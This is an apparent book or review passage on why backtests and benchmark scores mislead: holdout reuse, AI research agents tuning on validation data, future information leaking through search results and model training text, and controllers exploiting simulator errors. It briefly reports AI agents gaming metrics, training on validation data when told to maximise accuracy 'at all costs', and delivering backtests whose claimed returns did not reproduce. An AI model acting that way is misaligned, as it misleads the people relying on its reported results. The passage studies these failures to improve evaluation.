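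The training algorithm never receives the holdout labels, but the developer added a rhythm measure to the second version only because of errors on those recordings. If those errors were peculiar to a few noisy tapes, the new feature will raise the holdout score without improving results on new concerts. The same problem arises if the developer excludes awkward recordings after seeing them lower the score, or stops work once the score looks acceptable.

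An AI agent that reads the evaluation report and proposes the next version also carries information from the holdout into the controller, and it can do so hundreds of times overnight. Meiklejohn points out that starting a new branch of the code or asking a different agent to rerun the test does not restore the holdout, because the code already contains decisions based on the earlier results. The holdout is compromised only for that controller and its descendants. The same recordings can still be used as a clean test for an unrelated program, or as training data.

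### Fixed and adaptive questions

Statisticians call it *adaptive data analysis* when the results of earlier analyses of a dataset influence the choice of later ones. Here, each analysis is one scoring of a controller on the holdout.

Suppose first that a designer writes down *k* controllers before seeing any results, and scores each on *n* independent items as a fraction between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2*n*ε²). The chance that any of the *k* scores is that far off is at most *k* times as large. With probability 1 − δ, all the errors are therefore no larger than

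√(ln(2*k*/δ) / 2*n*).

The limit on the error in a holdout score grows like √(log *k* / *n*) for *k* questions and *n* test items, so adding questions raises it slowly. With 5,000 items and 95 per cent confidence, the limit is 1.9 percentage points for one question and 3.3 points for a thousand.

The limit no longer holds if the designer chooses a question after seeing earlier answers. Suppose the holdout consists of *n* coin flips, and she writes *k* random lists of guesses. She asks for the score of each list and reverses every list that scores below 50 per cent. On average, the lists now match the holdout on a fraction 1/2 + 0.4/√*n* of the flips. She then builds one more list by taking a majority vote among them for each flip. The small advantages add up, and while *k* is much smaller than *n* the new list scores about

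1/2 + 0.32 × √(*k*/*n*).

With 1,000 lists and 5,000 flips, the majority vote scores about 64 per cent on the holdout, while the best single list would score about 52 per cent. On new flips, every list is right half the time. The error depends on the ratio of lists (*k*) to flips (*n*), so scoring 50 sets of market-direction predictions on 250 trading days produces as much error as scoring 1,000 lists on 5,000 flips.

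Only the last question in this example is adaptive. It does so much harm because it depends on *k* yes-or-no answers, which could have come out in 2*ᵏ* ways. The designer has in effect chosen from 2*ᵏ* possible lists, and replacing *k* with 2*ᵏ* in the fixed-question formula gives an error of order √(*k*/*n*). *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses the same counting argument to bound the harm from any analysis whose results fit into *k* bits.

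Selecting features has an effect similar to voting among random guesses, which few designers would do. In a simulation by the statistician David Freedman, an analyst keeps the variables that look significantly related to an outcome and then fits a regression to them on the same data. Several variables appear related to the outcome in the regression, although none of them is. Dwork and colleagues based an experiment on this simulation, using synthetic data and letting the analyst also consult a holdout. Selecting variables with the help of an ordinary holdout overfitted the holdout, so it could no longer expose the false discovery. The researchers prevented this by answering the analyst's questions through a mechanism they had designed.

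### Thresholdout and the Ladder

With that mechanism, *Thresholdout*, the analyst can do anything with the training data but can use the holdout only indirectly. To check a controller, she submits a function that gives it a score between 0 and 1 on each item, and Thresholdout compares the function's average on the training data with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, she learns only that they agree. If they are far apart, she has overfitted the training data, and Thresholdout returns the holdout average with random noise added.

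The noise makes the answers *differentially private*, which means that no single item can change the probability of any answer by much. An analyst who cannot detect the influence of individual items cannot tune a controller to them. For a holdout of *n* independent items, Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with *n*, provided the number of times the analyst overfits stays within a limit that grows with *n*². The guarantee is much less useful for a backtest, because trading days are not independent draws from an unchanging market, and the noise needed to protect 250 of them could easily hide the difference between two strategies.

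Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the *Ladder* (2015) for a narrower task. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes that task as keeping an accurate leaderboard for a machine-learning competition. The Ladder updates its best score only when a new entry beats the old best, and it rounds the scores it releases. Contestants therefore learn almost nothing about the holdout from most entries.

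Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a stricter version that answers each entry with one bit, "improved" or "not improved". A contestant with 50 entries could receive any of 2⁴⁹ sequences of answers, since the first entry always counts as an improvement. If the contest stops at the seventh improvement, only about 14 million sequences can lead to that point. For 5,000 items, this smaller number reduces the guaranteed limit on the error from 6.3 to 4.7 points. A sharper formula for classification tasks roughly halves the limit when accuracy is high.

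### Why reused image benchmarks stayed informative

These are worst-case limits, and ordinary machine-learning research has done much better. Researchers tuned image classifiers against the same test sets for years. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two of the most popular, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original image-collection procedures. According to Bertran and colleagues' summary, accuracy dropped noticeably on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over. If reuse had caused most of the drop, the gains from years of tuning should have shrunk or vanished on the new images. A more likely cause is that the new images were slightly harder.

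Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined more than a hundred machine-learning competitions hosted on the website Kaggle. Contestants could see their public leaderboard scores throughout, but a separate test set decided the final ranking. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public leaderboard.

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and they can all be true at once. Mania and colleagues argue that competing models make very similar predictions, so a thousand entries amount to far fewer independent trials. Feldman and colleagues show that overfitting attacks are weaker when each item has many possible labels. A random guess among ImageNet's thousand categories is almost never right, so it reveals little. Zrnic and Hardt argue that analysts build on their latest results and first ideas, and do not search for the sequence of questions that would extract the most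 information from the holdout. Arora and Zhang argue that a successful recipe is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a training schedule, which is too short to encode the quirks of thousands of test images.

The test sets were also large, and the improvements were often bigger than the noise. A strategy search has neither advantage. A year has about 250 trading days, and two strategies whose true Sharpe ratios differ by 0.3 are almost indistinguishable after five years. The ImageNet and Kaggle results are therefore little reassurance for someone who has tuned a strategy on one short backtest. Reuse can cause harm in machine learning too. Bertran and colleagues cite a large reanalysis of automated searches over model settings by Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025). It found that overfitting in the choice of settings was common and usually mild, but some searches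 chose settings that did worse than the defaults.

### Validation and test scores of AI research agents

AI research agents make it faster to reuse a validation set, since they can write a model, read its score and try again without a person. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) studied such agents on MLE-bench, a benchmark of past Kaggle competitions. On a smaller version of the benchmark, the best combination of search method and editing steps raised the share of attempts that earned a medal from 39.6 to 47.7 per cent. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier experiments also showed a large gap between validation and test scores. If the agents had picked their final submissions by test score instead of validation score, their medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher.

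That figure overstates what a better validation method could recover. Picking a submission by its test score favors submissions that were lucky on the test set, and the medals depend on the same test scores. A method that selects submissions without using the test scores could not recover the part of the gain that comes from this luck.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then asked what caused the gap. They first let agents choose their own validation splits and report their own scores, as earlier systems had done. Test performance peaked early and then declined. In the alternative, which they call Hidden Consistent Evaluation, a separate program scored every candidate on the same 10 per cent of the labelled data and hid those labels from the agents. They chose the final submission using a further 10 per cent that was not used in the search. The table gives the average position on the Kaggle leaderboards,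 where 100 is the top.

| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Hidden Consistent Evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |

These averages imply gains of 15.0 and 19.7 points, though *AIRA2* reports 13.0 and 18.4 in its text. Either way, the gains are several times the standard errors of about 4 points.

Choosing the final submission on the reused 10 per cent worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched 10 per cent. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation caused the earlier decline and that the agents had not memorised their data. They also found bugs in the agents' scoring code, some of which gave useless models perfect validation scores. A search that selects the highest-scoring model will keep such a model and build on it.

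The noise that Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe still lets luck affect which candidate is selected. If every candidate has its own random validation split, the search tends to keep the one with the easiest split. On a shared split, an easy set of items raises every candidate's score, so most of the luck cancels out when the candidates are compared. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether the shared split, the hidden labels or the external scoring mattered most. They also warn that true overfitting may appear when agents have more computing power.

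Bertran and colleagues tested whether repeated scoring led to overfitting on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus made up to several hundred attempts per task and received only a score for each model. Validation and holdout results stayed close throughout. Replacing the score with a single bit did not make the final models worse, which suggests that the agents were choosing between broad strategies with large effects rather than responding to small differences in the score.

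The researchers also tested whether short recipes avoid overfitting. They had one language model condense each successful strategy into a 32-token prompt (roughly two dozen words), then gave the prompt to a fresh agent that had the training data but not the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent's model came within 5 per cent of the original or beat it.

The results changed when Bertran and colleagues let the agents open the validation data and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". On several tasks, the researchers also made overfitting easier by using smaller validation sets or wrong labels. The agents trained on validation examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the holdout result. Fresh agents working from a short prompt reproduced none of these 38 inflated results. They also failed to reproduce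 6 of the other 64, so this check gives some false alarms.

Automated search has therefore not made reusing a validation set disastrous when the set is large and the agent sees only scores. All eight of these validation sets had at least 5,000 items, drawn at random from the same source as the holdout. Trading agents don't have data like this. When Gencay had an agent compose a hundred strategies, the best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on the five-year design window and 0.18 over the next four years. The Sharpe ratio for buying and holding the same group of stocks also fell, from 1.15 to 0.60, so a less favourable market probably explains part of the drop.

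## When information from the future enters the test

A long holdout that nobody has looked at can still give a false result if the controller receives information from after the date of each decision. This leakage happens in three main ways. A feature (a quantity the controller computes from its data) may use later figures, a search tool may return pages written or updated later, and a language model may have learned the outcome from its training text. Each gives the controller part of the answer during the test, an advantage it loses in live use because the outcome has not happened yet. More data of the same kind does not help, because the leak recurs in every test.

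### Features computed with later data

If an error in the saver's code recorded each purchase at the same day's opening price instead of the next morning's, the backtest would treat her as holding the fund from the start of days that ended with a high price. Her simulated returns would then include gains made before the signal existed. In live trading, she cannot buy in the morning based on that afternoon's closing price.

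Gencay planted an extreme version of this error in a strategy that was given each stock's next-day return. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 on the design window, 2017–2021, and 51.5 on the holdout, 2022–2025. A momentum strategy without the leak scored about zero in both periods. The planted strategy also passed deflation with the highest possible score, 1.00, because deflation corrects only for luck in the search, and the high Sharpe ratios came from the leak. The holdout didn't expose the leak because the program computed the feature the same way there, so the strategy still received the next day's return every day.

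A two-digit Sharpe ratio should make a reader suspect the data, as Gencay says, but smaller leaks are harder to notice. Suppose a trader has one asset whose daily returns are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. If she always knows the next day's direction, she earns 0.80σ a day on average with a standard deviation of 0.60σ, for an annual Sharpe ratio of 21. If a leak only raises the share of days she predicts correctly from 50 to 55 per cent, her ratio is about 1.3. A strategy with that ratio looks good, and the holdout would appear to confirm it.

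Gencay's system prevents such leaks by keeping features that use later data out of the agent's catalogue and waiting until the following day to apply each signal. Some leakage is still possible. Gencay discloses that the 453 stocks come from a present-day list, which favours companies that survived. A language model could also choose a permitted feature because its training text described what worked in 2022.

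Agents that write their own backtests have no such protection. *FinCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents that had to find data on the web and build a backtest for a simulated investor, using nothing from after a set date. In 25 of 120 sessions, the agent delivered the strategy the investor wanted. Ten of those 25 failed the check that the data stayed within the cutoff, and one more used later information in the backtest itself. None of the remaining 14 supplied trades that reproduced its reported returns. The simulated investor, a language model, approved 23 per cent of all sessions, and every session it approved failed at least one automatic check.

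### Search results from after the cutoff

Researchers often test forecasting systems on questions that already have answers. They let the system search the web with a date filter meant to exclude anything published after the question opened. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these filters work.

Researchers took 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They collected about 100 pages per question using Google's date filter, and repeated the process with DuckDuckGo's date filter for 389 of the questions. A language model graded each page from 0, for no relevant later information, to 4, for a page that reveals the answer. People who graded 134 of the pages agreed exactly with the model on 76 per cent, and most disagreements were between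 neighbouring grades.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page giving major later evidence | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Many pages leaked later information because somebody had updated them. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google's filter returned a missile database first published in 2017, whose editors had added launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose main text had nothing recent, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on the page does not always help. One page gave 2020 as its last update but included the fact that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

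Even a missing event can be a clue. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, the filter returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025. It listed no war, so a forecaster could infer that the answer was no.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. They gave a language model 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training data ended. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only the clean pages, and 0.108 with the pages that contained major evidence or the answer. Only the clean pages would have existed in live use, and they barely improved the forecasts on these questions.

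The difference between 0.242 and 0.108 overstates how much leaked pages would affect an ordinary test. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer. The model also received only the leaked pages, about five per question, whereas a real search would mix them with many others. The same language model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages in the same way both times.

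Leakage was more common for older questions. On Google, about 46 per cent of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27 per cent for questions from 2025, probably because the older pages had more time to change. Extending a test further into the past to reduce noise therefore also increases contamination.

### Outcomes in the training text

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan of $765 million to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose about 318 per cent the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and asked it to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If a backtest shows this model the loan announcement and asks for a forecast, a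 correct answer may come from later reports of the price rise, which did not exist when a live forecast would have been made.

Gao and colleagues turn this question into a measure called *Lookahead Propensity*, or LAP. It is the sum of the probabilities of "up" and "down", so it is near 1 when the model commits to an answer and near 0 when it abstains. They then fit the equation

return = *a* + *b* × forecast + *c* × LAP + *d* × (forecast × LAP) + error.

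A positive *d* means that the model's forecasts predict returns better on the dates it appears to recall. In the test on news headlines, a forecast one step more favourable was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. When LAP was one standard deviation higher, that difference grew by 0.067 points, or about a third.

Companies that the press covers heavily may react more to news, which could also make *d* positive. Results from after December 2023, when the model's training data ended, help to rule this out. Average LAP fell almost to zero in 2024, as it should if it measures memory, and *d* was no longer distinguishable from zero. The change in *d* is weaker evidence than the fall in LAP, because LAP was near zero for almost every company, which left little variation from which to estimate *d*.

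Complete trading agents also do worse after the cutoff. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five of them, including FinMem and FinAgent, on NASDAQ-100 shares. All used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The researchers compared April–September 2021 with July–December 2024. The market rose by almost the same amount in both periods, 13.8 and 13.4 per cent, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62 per cent lower in the second period and their total returns 50 to 72 per cent lower.

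*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) used the same two half-years and five large technology stocks, and added simple trading rules for comparison. The figures below are percentage points of return above buying and holding the five stocks. Pitinf-Large is a commercial language model whose vendor limits its knowledge to January 2020.

| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
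| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random weights | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The last two strategies also fell by more than 10 points between these two periods, though they have no memory of 2021, so a fall does not by itself show that a model remembered anything. The agents changed their holdings only once a month, so they made six decisions per period. Benhenda calls the study a proof of concept. The study covers the same months as *Profit Mirage*, so the two results are not independent, and anything unusual about late 2024 would have affected both.

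*Profit Mirage* has more direct evidence of memory. Three leading models answered its 2,000 questions about prices and market events between January 2022 and June 2023, and their average scores on the four types of question ranged from 85 to 93 per cent. In another experiment, two small models were given extra training on market data from 2020 to 2022, including the half-year used as the test. Accuracy on that half-year rose from 52 to 72 per cent for one model and from 55 to 77 per cent for the other, but the extra training lowered accuracy by about a fifth on data that neither had seen.

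The researchers also changed the agents' inputs, for instance by removing an earnings report or replacing the prices with a random series. Between 69 and 82 per cent of the predictions stayed the same. This is less convincing evidence of memory, since an agent that nearly always recommends buying would also give the same answer. Running the same test on dates after the cutoff would have shown how much of the consistency came from memory.

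In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed the problem of changing markets by testing models on the same news. They trained twelve small language models from scratch, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each model labelled news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares, and a simulated portfolio bought shares with good news and bet against those with bad news. In the clean test, each year's headlines went to a model whose training text ended the year before. In the contaminated test, the 2024 model labelled all 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 3.20 in the clean test and 3.65 in the contaminated one.

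Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, or 0.264 per cent. This is the change in return associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference between the two models' labels, after controlling for the clean model's label. A second clean model that made different mistakes from the first could also produce a positive premium, because two imperfect readings of a headline contain more information than one. The rise in the Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 is a better guide to how much the contaminated test overstates performance.

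Coding tests have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects, and a model passes if its fix satisfies the project's tests. The original fixes are public, so they can enter the training text. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A score that depends on memorized fixes will not carry over to live work, where new bugs have no published fix.

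OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that reject correct repairs. These faults lower scores while leakage raises them, so the net error is unclear. The faults also favour models that remember the original repair, because it can pass tests that reject other correct ones.

### Stated and effective knowledge cutoffs

Testing a model only on dates after its vendor's stated cutoff may not keep remembered outcomes out of the test, because vendors define the cutoff differently. Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge, but the model's training data run to July 2025, so a test that began in March 2025 would overlap with them by several months. Training data can also be sparse for the months just before the stated date, because people keep writing about a month long after it ends.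 Cao and colleagues cite research in which effective cutoffs fell months before the reported ones.

In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) measure a model's cutoff from its answers. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, about facts that became public that month and were hard to predict from earlier information. The model answers without documents or web access, and they plot its accuracy by month. If accuracy declines significantly, they fit a curve that starts at a high level, falls in a straight line and ends at a low level. The *boundary* is the first month at the low level. They then repeat the calculation on 1,000 resampled sets of questions to see how far the boundary moves.

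| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Middle 90% of resampled dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March–July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024–April 2025 |
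| Qwen3.5-397B | None given | April 2025 | February–July 2025 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the fitted accuracy stays above its low level until May, three months after the stated cutoff. This boundary also varies by subject. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it was March 2026 for questions about overall market movements and August 2026 for economic policy. There may still be leakage after a boundary, because the low level can be above chance and the model may have learned individual facts from later months.

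*FinCutBench* also tested whether this knowledge improves forecasts. GPT-5.6 Sol recalled companies' earnings per share closely enough for 87 per cent of results published before its decline began and 31 per cent of those published after the boundary. When it had to forecast earnings using only material from before each quarter, its errors grew in the later period, but so did those of an older model used as a control, and the difference between the two did not change significantly. When four models ranked American shares and funds by expected return, their performance relative to the control fell clearly after the boundary, but there was no clear fall for Chinese assets. The ranking test had only three to six months of data after each boundary, but the results suggest that a model can recall an outcome without using it in every task.

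### Remedies and the signal that remains

For retrieval, El Lahib and colleagues recommend *frozen snapshots*, copies of web pages saved before the outcome, though they did not test this approach. Snapshots keep later edits from reaching the forecaster, but the order of the search results can still leak later information. A system from the company FutureSearch returns only saved pages but ranks them with live Google searches, so a page that became prominent because of what happened later may appear near the top. Snapshots also don't remove what the model learned in training.

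The simplest way to stop a model from using its memory of later events is to tell it to ignore them, but this works poorly. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) tested models on 350 cases involving US Supreme Court rulings, basketball salaries and share rankings. They found substantial leakage even with explicit instructions about the date, and they argue that models cannot reliably identify when they learned a fact.

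Their alternative splits the model's explanation into separate claims and checks when each became public. If any claim is too recent, the model has to write a new answer, and the final prediction may use only claims that passed. This reduced measured leakage by 75 to 99 per cent, but the measure covers only what the model writes down, so it can miss cases where a model chooses an answer because it remembers the outcome and then supports it with older facts. The method also relies on date-limited web searches, so it may let in updated pages like those El Lahib and colleagues found.

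Masking company names and dates removes the most obvious cues, but Benhenda cites work in which models recognised a company from other details, and Gao and colleagues cite a study in which masking did not prevent recall. Masking also removes information that a trader would legitimately have had.

*Adjusted decoding* tries to subtract the memory instead. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a score. The method of Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, runs the model twice, once with the financial data and once with a prompt designed to bring out what it remembers about that stock and date. It then uses

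adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the data − α × score from memory.

Suppose α is 1. With the data, "buy" scores 3 and "hold" scores 2. From memory alone, "buy" scores 4 and "hold" scores 1. The adjusted scores are 2 for "buy" and 3 for "hold", so the decision changes from "buy" to "hold". The method sets α separately for each stock and date, and raises it when the model is unusually confident without any data.

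This correction cut the final value of Qwen2.5-14B's simulated accounts for 2010–2020 by an average of 45 per cent across five famous stocks. It hardly changed the value for 2025, after the model's cutoff. One would expect removing memory to produce this pattern, although the method was partly designed to switch itself off when the model lacks confidence in its recall. Nobody knows what the model would have done without its memories, so the correction may also have removed some sound judgement. Li, Wang and Ma describe it as only a partial remedy.

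They also compared the remedies by how well each model's rank in the old period matched its rank in 2025. Eleven models traded a fund that follows the S&P 500. For every possible group of seven models, they calculated the rank correlation between Sharpe ratios in the two periods. The average correlation was 0.78 with no correction, 0.85 with adjusted decoding, 0.55 with hidden names and 0.48 with an instruction to ignore the future. The improvement from 0.78 to 0.85 is small for a test with eleven models and one later year. The larger falls suggest that a crude remedy can make a backtest less informative.

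Training a model only on dated text avoids having to find or subtract its memories of later events, but the builder must keep later information out at every stage. Yan and colleagues selected web pages by the year in which a crawler had saved them. They used a modern language model to write the examples that taught each model to follow instructions. Because the modern model could have introduced later facts, they restricted it to words from a source document of the right year and a list of common function words.

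Much of the signal remained in their clean models, whose Sharpe ratio of 3.20 was 88 per cent of the contaminated figure. PIT-4B, a larger dated model from another group, had a ratio of 3.37 in the clean test and 3.52 in the contaminated one. Models can evidently judge the tone of a headline without knowing what happened next. These ratios measure how well the labels predict returns, not what an investor would earn, because a portfolio that trades every day would have high costs.

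The result may not apply to other tasks or models. On El Lahib and colleagues' 93 questions, removing the leaked pages almost eliminated the benefit of searching. Yan and colleagues' models have 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model, and a clean backtest of one is weak evidence of how a larger model trained on recent text would perform. To test the larger model itself, a designer needs data from after its training text ends.

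## How controllers exploit errors in a simulator

Even with clean data from after the corpus, a score depends on how the simulator turns actions into results. If the simulator gets some results wrong, the search may pick a controller that scores well because of those errors. The resulting loss is mainly in S̄ − P, the part of the shortfall caused by an unfaithful test, so averaging over more simulated runs does not reduce it.

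### Why a search finds the errors

Suppose the designer of the robot gripper searches through many ways of grasping an object. The simulator predicts the success rate of most grasps about right, and the best of these succeeds 70 times out of 100. One grasp in a thousand is overrated because the simulated fingertips sink slightly into the object and the program treats this as a firm hold. Such a grasp succeeds 95 times out of 100 in the simulator but 30 times out of 100 in reality.

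If the search tries 100 grasps at random, it has about a 10 per cent chance of hitting the flaw at least once. The chance is 63 per cent with 1,000 grasps and almost 100 per cent with 10,000. The search ranks any flawed grasp it tries above every sound one, because 95 beats 70. Most search methods then make new versions by varying the best so far, so later trials cluster around the flaw and some exploit it more fully.

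The simulator may underrate other grasps just as often, but those errors do not offset the overrating, because the search discards the underrated grasps. A designer can therefore deploy a behaviour that the simulator badly misjudges even if it is accurate for the other 999 in 1,000.

Aoshima and Servin (2024), in *Examining the simulation-to-reality gap of a wheel loader digging in deformable terrain*, cite a robot navigation case in which simulated agents slid along walls into corners. This set off unrealistic collision physics and opened shortcuts through space that a real robot could not cross. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) point out in *Crossing the Reality Gap* that most engineers know roughly where their simulation tools are unreliable and avoid relying on those parts, but nothing stops an optimisation algorithm from exploiting them.

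Mouret and colleagues measured the effect on a four-legged robot whose gait had only two adjustable numbers. They scored each gait by the distance the robot covered in ten seconds. The best gaits from ten searches averaged 1,294 mm in simulation and 411 mm on the real robot. The real distances varied far more, with a standard deviation of 425 mm compared with 55 mm in simulation.

Because the gaits depended on only two settings, the researchers could map the whole range by running 5,500 experiments on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have a single important peak. In one region, gaits with high simulated scores had very low real ones. The simulator modelled slipping feet poorly and was least reliable for unstable gaits, in which small errors grow quickly. Many gaits still covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and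 in reality, so the simulator was good enough to find a useful gait, but its highest scores were a poor guide to which one to choose.

### Simulation optimisation bias

Designers rarely know the exact friction, mass or delay of a real machine. With *domain randomisation*, they train the controller on many versions of the simulator, each with values for these quantities drawn at random from plausible ranges. A controller that must work in all of these versions can't rely on one particular value of friction.

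The controller can still overfit the versions that she happened to draw. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give this effect a precise definition. Let θ stand for the controller's settings and ξ for one set of physical parameters, and let J(θ, ξ) be the controller's average score under those parameters. Averaging over the whole range of possible physics gives J(θ), and averaging over a sample of *n* versions gives Ĵₙ(θ). The *simulation optimisation bias* is

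E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0,

where both maxima run over all settings θ. The first term is the average best score on a sample of simulators, and the second is the best score that any controller could achieve over the full range. The bias cannot be negative, for the same reason that the best of many noisy trials overstates its score.

Muratore and colleagues illustrate this bias with a person about to be shot from a catapult on either Mars or Venus. The person doesn't know which planet it is and must choose one spring setting that keeps the average flight as low as possible. With 30 draws of the planet, the bias is about 0.9 metres, and it shrinks as the number of draws grows.

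The winner's overstatement consists of this bias and the *optimality gap*, the amount by which the chosen controller's true average falls below the best possible average. Neither can be observed directly, so Muratore and colleagues' algorithm, SPOTA, estimates the gap by comparing the controller with rivals.

1. It draws a set of simulators and trains a candidate controller on them.
2. It draws several fresh sets and trains a reference controller on each, starting from the candidate.
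3. It runs the candidate and each reference on that reference's own simulators, with the same starting positions and noise, and records how much better the reference does.
4. If the candidate beats a reference, the reference's training has got stuck. SPOTA substitutes a better reference if it has one, and otherwise counts the difference as zero.
5. It resamples the differences to calculate an upper confidence limit on their average. If the limit is below a threshold set by the designer, training stops. If not, SPOTA draws more simulators and starts again.

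A reference controller has an advantage because it was trained on the simulators used for the comparison. If training finds the best controller for each set of simulators, the estimated gap exceeds the true gap, on average, by exactly the simulation optimisation bias. A small estimate therefore implies that both the true gap and the bias are small. The method takes a lot of computing, since every round trains several controllers that nobody will deploy.

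Muratore and colleagues tested the resulting controllers on two machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to balance a pole. They ran each controller 40 times with the ball and 10 times with the pole. Controllers trained on a single version of the physics solved both tasks in simulation, but on the machines they failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial. Controllers trained with domain randomisation succeeded in most cases without further training.

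This is good evidence for randomisation on these two machines, but weak evidence for the stopping rule. A rival method, EPOpt, also randomised the physics but lacked the rule, and its controllers generally transferred too. The rule's guarantee assumes that the real machine lies within the range of simulated ones. All the controllers lost more performance on the cart than on the plate, and the researchers suspect the cause was a worn plastic gear that the simulator did not model. Drawing more values of mass and friction reduces the simulation optimisation bias, but it does not correct for parts the simulator leaves out.

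The designer also has to decide what to randomise and by how much. In the 1990s, Nick Jakobi proposed an early version of the idea, which was to hide badly modelled effects in an "envelope of noise". Mouret and colleagues object that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing the noise, and that it is hard to know how to add it for a walking robot. The ranges must be wide enough to include the real machine, but ranges that are too wide can make the task too hard, or produce an overcautious controller that performs worse because it allows for conditions it will never meet.

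### Overdesign in robot swarms

If a search exploits errors more fully the longer it runs, real performance should eventually fall while the simulated score keeps rising. In *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software* (2016), Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues looked for this effect, which they call *overdesign*, in robot swarms, groups of simple robots that act together without a leader. More optimisation in simulation improves the real swarm up to a point, then makes it worse.

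Overdesign resembles overfitting, with the simulator in place of the training data. The simulated score can't be used to decide when to stop tuning, because it keeps rising after live performance starts to fall.

The comparison with overfitting also suggests that more flexible controllers should transfer less well. A neural network can represent almost any behaviour, including ones that work only in one simulator. Ligot, Hasselmann and colleagues (2017) argue in *Automatic design of robot swarms* that such networks may be too powerful for this kind of design. The group's alternative, AutoMoDe, assembles controllers from a small set of ready-made behaviours, so the search has fewer ways to fit the simulator's quirks, but it may miss a good behaviour that the set cannot express. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) compared several methods for evolving neural networks for swarms in *Empirical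 assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, and concluded that overfitting was the main reason why good simulated performance often failed to transfer. Much of this evidence comes from one laboratory, which also proposed the hypothesis.

Real tests can find the turning point, but they are slow and expensive. In a thesis on designing robot swarms, Ligot proposes a cheaper check called *pseudo-reality*, a second simulator that differs from the one used in the search and only evaluates the result. In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, Ligot and Birattari used a fixed second simulator in one experiment and sampled many in another.

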